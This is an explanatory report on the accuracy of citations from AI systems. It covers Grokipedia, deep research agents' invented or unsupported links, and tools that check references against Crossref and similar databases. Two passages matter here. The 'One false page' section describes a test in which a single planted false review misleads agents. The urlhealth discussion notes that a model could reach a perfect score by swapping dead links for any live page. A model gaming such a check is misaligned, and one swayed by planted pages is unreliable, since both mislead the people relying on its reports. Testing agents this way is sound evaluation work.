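| True, according to Wikipedia | 86.0% | 79.1% |
| False, according to Wikipedia | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Unverifiable in Wikipedia | 13.3% | 19.1% |
| True, according to other websites | 76.3% | 73.4% |
| False, according to other websites | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Unverifiable on other websites | 23.0% | 24.9% |
| Average length in words | 2,016 | 7,376 |

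Grokipedia's wording was much closer to Wikipedia's, yet Wikipedia supported fewer of its claims. Saeed and Razniewski call this the "retrieval trap", because a text can resemble a reliable source without being as reliable. Their conclusion is sound and matters to teachers, who might take familiar wording as a sign of reliability.

This comparison does not show that retrieval made Grokipedia less accurate. Two different models wrote the articles, and GPT-5-mini may be better at this task than the version of Grok that xAI used. Nobody outside xAI knows how much Grok retrieved for a given article, or whether a false sentence came from a bad web page, a misreading or the model's own memory. Grok's task was also different, because it was changing Wikipedia's articles and adding to them.

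That assignment could distort the comparison. If Grok corrected a mistake in Wikipedia, a judge that relies on Wikipedia would mark the correction as false. This can't explain much of the difference in false claims, because Grokipedia's false rate was almost the same when the judge used other websites. It may explain some of the difference in true claims, which shrank from 6.9 to 2.9 percentage points with those websites.

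Differences in article length also complicate the comparison. The limit of ten claims per article amounts to about one per 200 words for GPT-5-mini, but one per 740 words for Grokipedia. Longer articles also have room for minor details, which are harder to confirm and easier to get wrong, so GPT-5-mini might have done worse if it had needed to write 7,000 words.

For someone who reads a whole article, though, the extra length makes Grokipedia's disadvantage bigger. If both false rates held throughout, and both encyclopedias made equally many claims per word, a Grokipedia article would contain about eight times as many false claims:

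(7,376 / 2,016) × (1.8 / 0.8) ≈ 8.2

The choice of subjects also favoured articles written from memory, because the pages that thousands of volunteers have edited are about famous people, countries and events, which models recall most accurately. Retrieval should help most on obscure subjects, like many of those in LLMpedia. To measure its effect, researchers would need to have one model write about the same subjects at the same target length, with and without access to Wikipedia, and check both sets of articles against other sources.

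## Citations in long reports by deep research agents

A deep research agent is a model that plans a report, searches the web, reads some of what it finds, searches again to fill the gaps and then writes a long report with citations. STORM, which used simulated interviews, was a forerunner. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity now offer such agents, and a teacher can use one to get a briefing on the causes of the First World War with dozens of links.

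Most of the citations are web addresses, so the first step in checking whether a cited work exists is to open the link. If the link doesn't open, the agent may have invented it, or the page may have since disappeared.

### Dead links and invented links

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tried to tell the two apart in two large collections of links. The first came from DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks in Chinese and English, and covered ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper reports 53,090 links in this collection, but its counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269, so the total probably includes systems that the researchers left out of the analysis. The second had 168,021 links from three more recent models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1),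 which answered 2,177 questions by experts in 32 fields.

A program requested each address and counted the link as dead if the server returned an error or didn't respond. Error 403, which means that the server refuses access, didn't count because many sites block programs but not people. The program then looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old copies of web pages. Rao and colleagues classed a dead link as stale, meaning that the page had existed but was gone, if the archive had a copy from any date, and as fabricated if it had none.

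| System | Links | Dead | Stale | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's agent (Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research) | 11,309 | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's agent (Deep Research) | 4,121 | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 4.8% | 3.0% |

Fabrication rates across all ten systems ranged from 3.0% to 13.3%, both shown in this table. Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent links more often than models that run a simpler search (10.7% against 4.8%). But they tested only two agents, and Google's supplied 73% of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than the average for simple search. The researchers suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, while Google's may assemble plausible addresses from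 pieces of real ones, but they couldn't inspect the inner workings of either system.

### Are the rates lower bounds?

Rao and colleagues call their fabrication rates conservative lower bounds. The method doesn't guarantee this, because the archive has never saved many real pages. When one of those disappears, the program counts its link as fabricated. Suppose the archive has copies of a share c of the real pages that have gone dead, and of no invented ones. Then:

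true fabricated rate = measured fabricated rate − measured stale rate × (1 − c) / c

| Dead pages that the archive had saved (c) | Google's agent | OpenAI's agent |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13.3% | 3.5% |
| 90% | 12.7% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 12.0% | 1.9% |
| 70% | 11.1% | 0.7% |

Gaps in the archive could therefore explain most of the links that OpenAI's agent seems to have invented, but few of those from Google's agent. The difference between the two agents remains after allowing for these gaps, and may be larger than the published rates suggest.

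The program also counted failed connections as dead links. When the researchers reopened 65 such links from the second collection in a real browser, about half led to working sites.

Other errors make the rates too low. In the second collection, servers refused 6.6% to 17.0% of the requests, depending on the model, and most of the refusals came from academic publishers. The researchers reopened 383 of the refused links and classed 99.7% as not dead. But for 83.8% of the 383, the browser reached only a paywall or a block page, which a publisher's site may also show for an article that doesn't exist. The published rates are therefore estimates that could be too high or too low.

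### Fields and numbers of links

Dead links were least common in business (5.4%) and most common in theology (11.4%). Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate varied more, from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare and medicine. These rates combine stale and fabricated links. Rao and colleagues took the links from the pages each model's search tool returned, and a model may not have cited all of them. That may be why 18% of GPT-5.1's links went to Reddit, although the prompt asked for scholarly sources. The differences between fields probably depend more on how long web pages last and how well search engines keep up with changes than on how often models invent links.

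The share of fabricated links did not consistently rise or fall with the number of links. Google's agent gave about 113 links per report, of which about 15 were fabricated, while OpenAI's gave 41, of which one or two were fabricated. GPT-4.1 mini gave only about three links per answer, and 7.4% of them were fabricated.

### Letting the model check its own links

Rao and colleagues also released urlhealth, an 83-line program that a model can call while it writes. The program labels a link live if the page opens. If the server returns "not found", the program labels the link dead when the archive has a copy and likely hallucinated when the archive has none. It labels all other links unknown.

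The researchers had the three newer models answer 435 of the expert questions, using the tool to replace bad links as they went. They report that the share of dead links, including fabricated ones, fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the paper's detailed results, however, the final shares are 2.4% for GPT-5.1, 0.7% for Gemini and 0.5% for Claude.

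The tool couldn't classify 10% of Gemini's links and about 20% of the other two models'. In a browser test of 600 unclassified links from the earlier answers, 11% were dead. If the same share of these unclassified links were dead, that would add another one or two dead links in every 100 and put all three models above 1%. The improvement is still large for a very simple tool.

The tool works only if the model acts on the result. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, called the tool but then proposed the rejected links again, in one case for 14 rounds. The experiment also didn't test whether the replacement links supported the text, so a model could get a perfect score by replacing each dead link with any live page on the same topic.

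### Whether the page supports the sentence

In DeepResearch Bench, a judge model checks whether each cited page supports the claim it is cited for. Rao and colleagues summarise the results as 78% citation accuracy for OpenAI's agent and up to 94% for Claude with search. They also describe DRACO, a 2026 benchmark of 100 tasks taken from real requests to Perplexity, on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, 2026) reports citation accuracy of 40% to 80%.

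Another common claim is that agents' links nearly always work but that their "factual accuracy" is only 39% to 77%. *Citation Reliability in AI Literature Reviews* (Laurent, 2026) is among the papers that repeat it. The claim comes from *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the accounting firm PwC. They gave 14 models the same search tools, then used a program to extract every pair of a sentence and a link from the reports and test whether the link opened. A judge model then decided whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence.

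| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Page supports sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The last column measures whether the cited pages support the report's claims, not whether the claims are true. The scoring is also strict and probably makes the agents look worse than they are. The program applies a link at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including any that the link wasn't meant to cover. When a sentence has two links, the judge scores each separately, so if each page supports half of the sentence, both links fail. The sample may also be small. Onweller and colleagues describe 130 questions,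 but the share of questions on which each model produced a usable report is always a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests that each model answered about 30.

Much of the gap between 39% and 94% may come from how judges treat partial support. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of agents on open questions in biomedicine, counts partial support separately. Of 4,649 citations with a real identifier, 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. Citation accuracy is therefore 37% if only full support counts and 84% if partial support also counts. A second judge rated 10.6% as pointing to the wrong paper. Both judges read only titles and abstracts, so some papers rated as partial support may fully support the claim in their main text.

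Both conventions are valid, but they suit different purposes. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark from November, counts a source that backs only one component of a claim as partial support. That may be enough for a reader who wants background on a subject, but a student who copies a date into an essay needs the cited page to contain that date.

*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) found that 10% to 20% of claims in financial reports could not be verified from their citations. One report stated that Britain's competition authority closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024 and cited the authority's own page on the case, which gives the closing date as 3 November. The link works and the rest of the claim is correct, so only someone who checks the date will notice the error. Another report correctly stated that Synopsys was buying Ansys for $35 billion, but its link did not work and the Wayback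 Machine had no copy of the page.

All these rates ignore claims that have no citation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, measured support among cited claims and among all claims. For OpenAI's agent on one set of questions, sources supported 63.6% of cited claims but only 28.8% of all claims. Dividing the second figure by the first shows that only about 45% of the claims had a citation.

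### The right paper with the wrong number

Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (September 2026) reported that AI models now rarely invent references but often cite real papers for claims those papers never made. Its source is a medRxiv preprint by Shin and colleagues, who had three models with web search write 270 reviews of cardiology topics and checked all 8,050 references against PubMed. The share of problematic references was 11.5% for GPT-5.5, 29.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

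Only 0.6% of the problematic references were pure fabrications, which is fewer than one in 500 of all references. In 77% of the problematic references, the PubMed identifier was valid but belonged to an entirely different article. A database lookup can catch this kind of altered citation. The paper named in the reference may still support the text, so Yesil Science's description overstates the result it reports.

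Yesil Science also concludes that popular topics are just as prone to errors as obscure ones. But the test for a difference gave p = 0.052, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the result doesn't rule one out.

### How claims change on the way to the report

Many agents consist of several models that pass text to one another. A searcher summarises web pages, a researcher writes notes from the summaries, and an orchestrator turns the notes into a report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compare this to the game of telephone in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*. They tested each part of three open-source agents against only the input it received, so that mistakes made earlier weren't counted against it. A sentence counted as a mistake if the part's input didn't support it, if it relied on uncited input, or if its citations were missing or incomplete.

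| Part of the system | Nvidia AI-Q | MS-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Excerpts copied from a page | 3.8% | 6.4% |
| Searcher's summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8% | 46.6% |
| Chapter writer | – | 61.6% |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% |

The most useful contrast is in the second row. MS-Agent's searcher summarises one page at a time and made almost no mistakes, although it runs on GPT-5 nano. AI-Q's searcher merges all the pages that a query returns into one summary, so the model has to keep track of which fact came from which page, and it often fails. The systems also use different models, so merging may not explain the whole gap.

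Most of these mistakes are faulty citations rather than false statements. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final report began with the orchestrator. About 31% of those were hallucinations, and the rest were faulty citations. These percentages are approximate, because the automatic judge agreed with human annotators on only 76% of 50 sentences.

Hirsch and colleagues then told the orchestrator not to use uncited information and gave it excerpts from the original pages instead of the researcher's notes. With both changes, the share of fully supported claims rose by a modest five percentage points, and the quality of the reports did not fall.

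### More searching and longer reports

To test whether agents that search more make fewer mistakes, Onweller and colleagues limited the number of tool calls, such as searches, that two models could make. The table shows how often the cited page supported the sentence that cited it.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
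| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Links kept working and pages stayed on topic, so a casual check would have missed the decline. Onweller and colleagues describe the average drop as 42%, but it is 42 percentage points, which is more than half of the starting level. They attribute the drop to information overload, in which a model with many sources confuses what each one contains.

The direction of the effect is plausible and fits the problem with merged summaries, but its size is uncertain. The paper doesn't report how many citations each figure covers. For example, 80.0% could be four out of five and 78.6% could be eleven out of fourteen, in which case GPT-5.4's steep early fall might be partly due to chance. An agent that searches more may also attach more links to each sentence, which the scoring method penalises.

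The length of the report may also matter. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) cites earlier studies in which longer answers were less accurate and support from the sources weakened towards the end of long texts. Chaganti's own experiment with a small model suggests a partial remedy. When the model was given 1,500 characters of each source instead of 400, the share of cited claims that their sources supported rose from 45% to 58%. In Onweller's test, by contrast, collecting more sources seemed to hurt. Chaganti's model was tiny by current standards, and larger ones may gain less because they may already read enough of each page.

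### One false page

An agent can also cite its source accurately and still be wrong because the source is wrong. *DRNoise* (2026) measures this with 100 questions that an agent can answer only by combining several records. In one, the agent must identify the supplier that had a valid safety certificate and delivered all its March shipments on time. The records point to Brindle Components, but no single document states this. The researchers then added one ordinary-looking trade review that names a different company, and ran the test again.

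| Model | Correct without the false page | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |

The true records were still available, and the agents often retrieved some of them, but they tended to stop searching once they had a page that answered the question directly. Instructions to verify the answer helped but did not solve the problem. The design of the agent also matters. GPT-5.4 lost 48 points instead of 66 when it ran in a different agent framework.

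This test is close to a worst case because the false answer was explicit, while the true one took work to find. It also required short answers rather than long reports. On a topic like photosynthesis, hundreds of pages state the correct answer, so one bad page would have much less influence. The danger is greater on narrow subjects such as local history, where the only page that answers a question directly may be wrong. A prompt in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) gives a sensible check for such a page: identify its central claim, search for independent support, and find out whether the institution it cites publishes such work.

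### Damage from revision

Asking an agent to revise a report can damage parts that were fine. Chen and colleagues had five agents write reports and then revise them after a request for missing content, a request about format, or a general instruction to reflect on the report and improve it. The agents carried out about nine in ten of the specific requests, but they lost or weakened 16% to 28% of the required points that their first drafts had covered.

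Citations also got worse, even when the user asked only for something like bullet points. After such requests, the share of cited claims that their sources supported fell by 9 to 20 percentage points for OpenAI's agent, depending on the set of questions. Perplexity's agent had a much larger drop when told to reflect, from 71.7% to about 16% on one set of questions. A drop that large may mean that the agent lost its links between drafts, rather than that it misread its sources. For DR Tulu, an open model trained to write such reports, the share rose or fell by no more than six points.

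Better prompts and a separate reviser agent did not reliably fix these problems. A teacher who has already checked a report's citations would do better to make small changes by hand, because each new version from the agent needs checking again.

### Agents of late 2026

Repeating a request gives little help in finding the good sources, because the reports share so few links. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) gave Google's April 2026 agent the same cybersecurity prompt ten times. The reports had a median of 79 different links each. For every pair of reports, the researchers divided the number of shared links by the number of different links in the two together. The median was just over 0.01, which means that two typical reports had only about two links in common. The reports agreed somewhat more on which organisations, products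 and other named things to mention (0.12).

Different links can still be good ones, since many pages can support the same fact. But the low overlap rules out Naser's filter of keeping only the citations that a model repeats, because almost none would remain. This result comes from one prompt on one agent.

A limited search found no large audit of citation support in long reports by the newest agents. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (November 2026) is the closest study, and it examines how systems including Astra and Sonnet describe earlier research on a question. The systems tended to present a loosely related paper as a near match for the question. When the researchers supplied the papers to rule out poor search as the cause, independent checks rejected 26 of 38 claims that a paper was a near match. With so few claims, the true share could be anywhere from 38% to 100%.

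The papers were real, and in most cases the answer still acknowledged that the question was open, so the error was in how it described a particular paper. A student who relied on that description would think someone had already done the work. When the systems checked their own claims, they rejected 21 of the 26 wrong ones and kept 9 of the 12 correct ones.

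## Checking citations against Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar

Many references in textbooks and essays have no link to open, so a person or a program has to check them by looking the works up in a scholarly database. These lookups catch most invented references, but they also fail to find some real works. In a text with few invented references, these false alarms can outnumber the invented references caught.

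### From reference to verdict

The program first parses the reference into title, authors, year and other details. This step causes errors because reference styles vary so much. Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, found that a parser with fixed rules extracted author names with 85.6% accuracy, and that having a language model reread the text raised this to 98.2%.

Next, the program queries the databases, by DOI if the reference has one and otherwise by title, and receives a few candidate records. It then scores how closely each candidate matches. Naser's program gives up to 100 points each for the title, authors and year, and weights them:

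score = 0.6 × title + 0.2 × authors + 0.2 × year

The title's points are the percentage of all the different words in the two titles that appear in both. Suppose a model cites a real paper but leaves out three of the ten different words in its title, gets two of the four authors wrong and gives the right year. The title gets 70 points, the authors 50 and the year 100:

0.6 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.2 × 100 = 42 + 10 + 20 = 72

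The last step is to classify the citation. Naser calls a score of 80 or more "confirmed", 65 to 79 "probable" and anything lower "hallucinated", so this citation is probable. A checker can accept confirmed citations, correct probable ones from the record if it is for the work the writer meant, and flag the rest for a person to examine.

These weights let some altered citations pass. A citation with the exact title and the right year scores 80 even if every author is wrong, and the journal, pages and DOI don't affect the score.

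To validate the program, Naser had GPT-4.1-mini search the web for 75 citations that the program had confirmed and 75 that it had flagged as hallucinated. GPT-4.1-mini classified all the confirmed citations as real, along with 8 of the flagged ones, so by this measure about one flag in nine was a false alarm. No person checked these results, and a web search can turn up a page that repeats an invented reference.

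### What a flag is worth

The share of flags that are right depends on the text as well as the checker. If f is the share of citations that are fabricated, m is the share of real works that the lookup misses, and the checker flags every fabricated citation, then:

share of flags that are right = f / (f + (1 − f) × m)

The table assumes that the lookup misses 1.5% of real works. It compares 10,000 citations from published papers, where the fabrication rate is close to Zhao's estimate for biomedicine, to 10,000 that a weak model recalled from memory.

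| | Published papers | Recalled by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Share fabricated | 0.3% | 40% |
| Fabricated citations flagged | 30 | 4,000 |
| Real citations flagged | about 150 | 90 |
| Flags that are right | 17% | 98% |

The checker is the same in both columns, but only about one flag in six is right in the first.

Xu and colleagues tested their own verifier on reference lists written by models and on published papers. It searches for a title in its store of earlier results, then in the computing database DBLP and Google Scholar, and then on the open web. If all of these fail, a language model parses the reference again and the search restarts. In the lists written by models, 392 of 400 sampled flags (98%) were correct. The verifier also flagged 2,530 of 2.2 million citations in published computer science papers, which 16 research assistants spent about a month checking by hand. Only 739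 (29%) were invalid. Another 1,301 were real works that the verifier missed, and 490 were websites and other non-academic sources. The verifier wrongly flagged fewer than one citation in 1,000, but most of its flags were still wrong because invalid citations were even rarer.

*HALLMARK* (2026) tests language models as citation checkers. If 2% of citations were fabricated, only 16.3% of the best independent checker's flags would be correct. Flagging a citation whenever any single database had no match gave false alarms on 73% of valid citations, while a rule based on consensus among the same databases reduced that to 5%. Eight of the twelve models also flagged too many papers from 2024 and 2025, apparently because the models didn't recognise them.

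In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) used a program that accepts only exact matches and leaves about five to ten references per paper for a person to check. The program contains no AI, so reviewers can use it even for conferences that forbid AI tools. With it, the team found 38 citations with nonexistent titles in 353 supercomputing papers from 2025, and none in papers from the same conferences in 2021.

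### Copying a record instead of recalling it

A lookup can also supply the right details for a reference. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* measures how much this helps. BibTeX is a file format that stores each detail of a reference in its own labelled field. Delip Rao and Chris Callison-Burch asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search, for the BibTeX entries of 931 papers. The prompt gave each paper's title and first author (or both authors if there were two), so the study tests whether a model can describe a known paper, not whether it invents papers.

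The papers came from AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. Among them, 393 were some of the most cited in their fields, 347 had few citations, and 191 were from 2025 or 2026, mostly too recent for the models to have learned about them in training. The researchers compared each part of a citation with records from publishers and databases, and accepted the details of either the preprint or the published version.

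| Field | All papers | Most cited | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of publication | 91.1% | 99.4% | 72.4% |
| Authors | 91.1% | 97.3% | 79.8% |
| Year | 88.3% | 98.7% | 67.0% |
| Journal or conference | 87.6% | 97.4% | 67.0% |
| Volume | 83.3% | 89.8% | 57.2% |
| Title | 80.6% | 90.6% | 71.6% |
| Pages | 77.5% | 93.2% | 41.4% |
| DOI | 75.5% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Issue number | 72.0% | 74.1% | 59.3% |
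| All fields | 83.6% | 92.7% | 65.0% |

Only 50.9% of the entries were correct in every field. Most of the errors were omissions, as models left out 10.1% of the details and invented 1.8%. The figure for authors required only the first author's surname to match, and accuracy fell to 79.6% when every surname had to match. The figure for titles is strict, since the prompt supplied the title and most of the errors were small differences in formatting.

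The models searched the web for 97.4% of the entries, so failing to search explains few of the errors. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the models often found the right paper but then wrote its details from memory. They couldn't confirm this, because the companies' search tools don't show which details a model copied.

They then gave the models clibib, a program that takes an identifier such as a DOI and fetches the publisher's record without using a language model. It mainly uses a server built for the reference manager Zotero.

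### During writing or afterwards

Rao and Callison-Burch tried clibib in two ways. In the first, the model found the paper, called clibib and wrote the entry. In the second, a program fetched the record after the model had finished, and the model revised its entry field by field. Google's software didn't allow the first method, so they tested Gemini with only the second.

| Share of details correct | No lookup | During writing | Afterwards |
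|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.4% | 86.7% | 92.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.9% | – | 94.9% |

The difference between the paper's overall figures, 85.3% during writing and 91.5% afterwards, is partly due to Gemini, the most accurate of the three models, which only the second figure includes. Without Gemini, the second figure is about 90%. Revision afterwards also spoiled fewer of the details that had been correct, 0.8% compared with 4.8% during writing, and it raised the share of completely correct entries from 50.9% to 78.3%.

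But the two methods probably didn't start from the same information. During writing, the model had to find the paper's identifier itself, whereas the program that ran afterwards used the address, DOI or title apparently stored with each test paper, according to the published procedure. That would help explain why GPT-5 corrected only 15% of the details it had taken from a wrong paper during writing, but 57% when it revised afterwards. A checker working from an ordinary bibliography has only what the model wrote, so it may look up the wrong paper too.

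During writing, clibib found nothing in 11% of lookups. The failure rate was 18% in AI, where many workshop papers and preprints have no DOI, and 3% in quantum computing. When a lookup fails, the citation stays as the model wrote it.

A model can also introduce errors when it retypes a record. The paper describes an earlier test by Szeider in which 82.7% of entries were perfect when the software exported them directly from DBLP, compared with 28.2% when the model relied on web search.

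Every paper in the BibTeX study was real, so the study can't show which method handles invented papers better. If the check happens during writing, the model can choose another source before it builds a paragraph on one that doesn't exist. Removing an invented reference afterwards leaves the sentence that cited it without a source. But a check afterwards covers the text readers will see and doesn't depend on the model calling the tool, so a careful publisher would do both.

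### How accurate the checkers are

CheckIfExist is a free website that checks references one at a time or in batches. As Abbonato (2026), in *CheckIfExist*, explains, it asks Crossref for three candidates and turns to Semantic Scholar if there are none. If the best score is below 70 or any detail looks wrong, it queries Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and compares the author lists. When the title matches well but the authors don't, it starts from this formula:

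confidence = title − 0.5 × (100 − authors)

CheckIfExist gives a citation with an exact title and half the authors wrong a score of 100 − 25 = 75, then deducts more for each suspicious name. Naser's system would give the same citation 90 if the year were right, so CheckIfExist is much stricter about authors. But it also treats an author as suspicious if one of the databases leaves that name out, so a correct citation can lose points.

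*Hallucination Detector* (2026) notes that CheckIfExist came out without a measured accuracy. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) have since tested CheckIfExist and four other tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found problems in 33.

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Valid references flagged (of 71) |
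|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The best tools missed almost none of the problem references but flagged about half of the valid ones. The sample is small, and 26 of the 33 problem references came from one document. Some tools were also poorly suited to the test. HalRef is made for papers in the layout of one computational linguistics society. HalluCiteChecker (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026), designed to run offline on a laptop in seconds, searches only local copies of arXiv and two computing databases.

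Systems that also search the web and use a language model as judge raise fewer false alarms. CiteAudit (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) first searches references it has already verified, then the web, and finally sources such as Google Scholar and publishers' pages. Its judge accepts a reference only if all the main details are consistent with the evidence. The developers tested it on 2,889 valid and 467 faulty citations from real manuscripts. In October, Tong, Nie and Zhang (*CiteAnchor*, 2026) used the same citations to test a newer system, which distinguishes details that a record contradicts from details that the record lacks.

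| System | Faulty citations caught | Valid citations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit with Gemini 3 Flash | 95.1% | 5.2% |
| CiteAudit with GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.3% | 4.2% |
| CiteAnchor with GPT-5.6 Luna | 80.9% | 1.9% |
| GPTZero, a commercial service | 72.4% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna without lookup | 25.7% | 1.9% |

The last row shows how much the lookup contributes. With the same model and the same rate of false alarms, CiteAnchor caught three times as many faulty citations. Checking all 3,356 citations cost about $12, or less than half a cent each. CiteAudit's results vary so much between models that its published accuracy may not hold for another installation.

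The hardest citations to catch are real works with one wrong detail. Li, Lin and Ma altered a single field in each of 1,156 references. Hallucinator, which judges a reference by its title and authors, caught only 24.5% of them, although it had caught 29 of the 33 problem references in Badalova and Mayr's test. Li, Lin and Ma's own system, CiteTracer, compares every field and caught 99.8%. They designed the alterations to fit CiteTracer's categories, so it would probably score lower in an independent test. On 957 fabricated references from rejected conference papers, CiteTracer flagged 97.1% and marked the rest as unresolved, its verdict for details that no database can settle. That set had no valid references, so it can't be used to measure false alarms. In the first test, CiteTracer labelled 3.3% of the valid references as hallucinated.

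Automatically correcting a faulty citation also risks replacing an invented reference with a real paper that the writer never used. Tong and colleagues could trace 252 of 423 faulty citations to a single real work, and in 73% of those only the listed authors were wrong. CiteAnchor proposed a source for about two thirds of the traceable citations, and 95% of its proposals were right. It correctly rejected 92% of the untraceable citations without suggesting a replacement, compared with 31% for the same model using ordinary web search.

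### Judging a citation by its wording

Naser also trained a classifier that uses no database, only 27 features of the citation's text, such as title length and number of authors. Citations that failed the lookup named slightly fewer authors on average than confirmed ones (1.81 against 2.07), contained "et al." less often (5% against 22%) and had somewhat more recent dates.

The classifier labelled 79.1% of citations correctly, compared with 58.3% if every citation were labelled real. Given a random pair of one failed and one confirmed citation, it ranked the failed one as more suspicious 87.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For models whose output wasn't in its training data, this fell to an average of 83.4%, ranging from 91.6% for GPT-4o-mini to 67.2% for Kimi K2.5.

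These figures measure agreement with Naser's strict cut-off of 80, and most citations that scored below it probably referred to real papers. The classifier may therefore have learned in part to predict which references match badly. Some of the confirmed papers also came from lists in the prompts, so a clue such as "et al." could reflect how those lists were written. Naser suggests using the classifier as a first filter and estimates that it could save 40 to 60% of lookups. It is reasonable to use it to decide which references to look up first, but its output alone is weak evidence that any particular reference is fabricated.

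### What the databases leave out

Abbonato writes that Crossref may lack preprints, regional journals and older publications, that Semantic Scholar is strongest in computing and biomedicine, and that OpenAlex covers more open-access and non-English work but has records of varying quality. Even a work that is in a database can fail to match. Bienz and colleagues' program flagged preprints whose earlier versions had different details, and papers from USENIX, a computing association whose publications the databases record inconsistently.

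Citations to books are a particular problem in teaching material for history or literature. Tong and colleagues' set of 423 faulty citations includes only four books, so CiteAnchor's results give little evidence of how it would handle a history reading list. A checker for such a list should at least search Google Books, as CiteAnchor and Bienz's program do, and a person can also try a library catalogue.

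Lesson plans also cite museum pages, curriculum documents and worksheets, which may not appear in scholarly databases. CiteTracer marks non-academic sources as unresolved and leaves them for a person to check, which is better than calling them fake. A limited search found no measurements of how often database checks wrongly flag classroom resources or works in languages other than English.

A wider search can instead lead a tool to accept invented references, because these also appear on the web. In one of Tong's examples, CiteAudit accepted a nonexistent survey of language models after finding a web page with the same title and authors. The reference's arXiv number belonged to a different paper. CiteAudit also accepted a reference to a real paper on three-dimensional molecules, although seven of the ten authors listed were wrong, and attributed the mismatch to differences between records.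 Bienz and colleagues traced one citation to an unfinished paper with empty figures that someone had uploaded to ResearchGate on the day of the citing paper's submission deadline.

### Whether the work supports the claim

None of the checkers in the two tables above tests whether a cited work supports the text. CiteAnchor, for instance, receives only the reference, without the sentence that cites it. Correcting a reference can make an unsupported citation more convincing. If its year and journal were corrected, the citation of Ruben's paper on heavy oxygen would score 100, even though the paper has nothing to do with the colour of leaves.

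Two other tools, BibAgent and CiteGuard, do compare claims with source documents, according to *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*. A limited search found no published error rates for either, or for any tool that checks both whether a cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. The closest evidence comes from models that judge whether sources support the claims in research reports. The model used in Hirsch's study of deep research agents disagreed with human annotators about a quarter of the time. People can use such a model to decide which citations to check first, but they still have to read the sources themselves.
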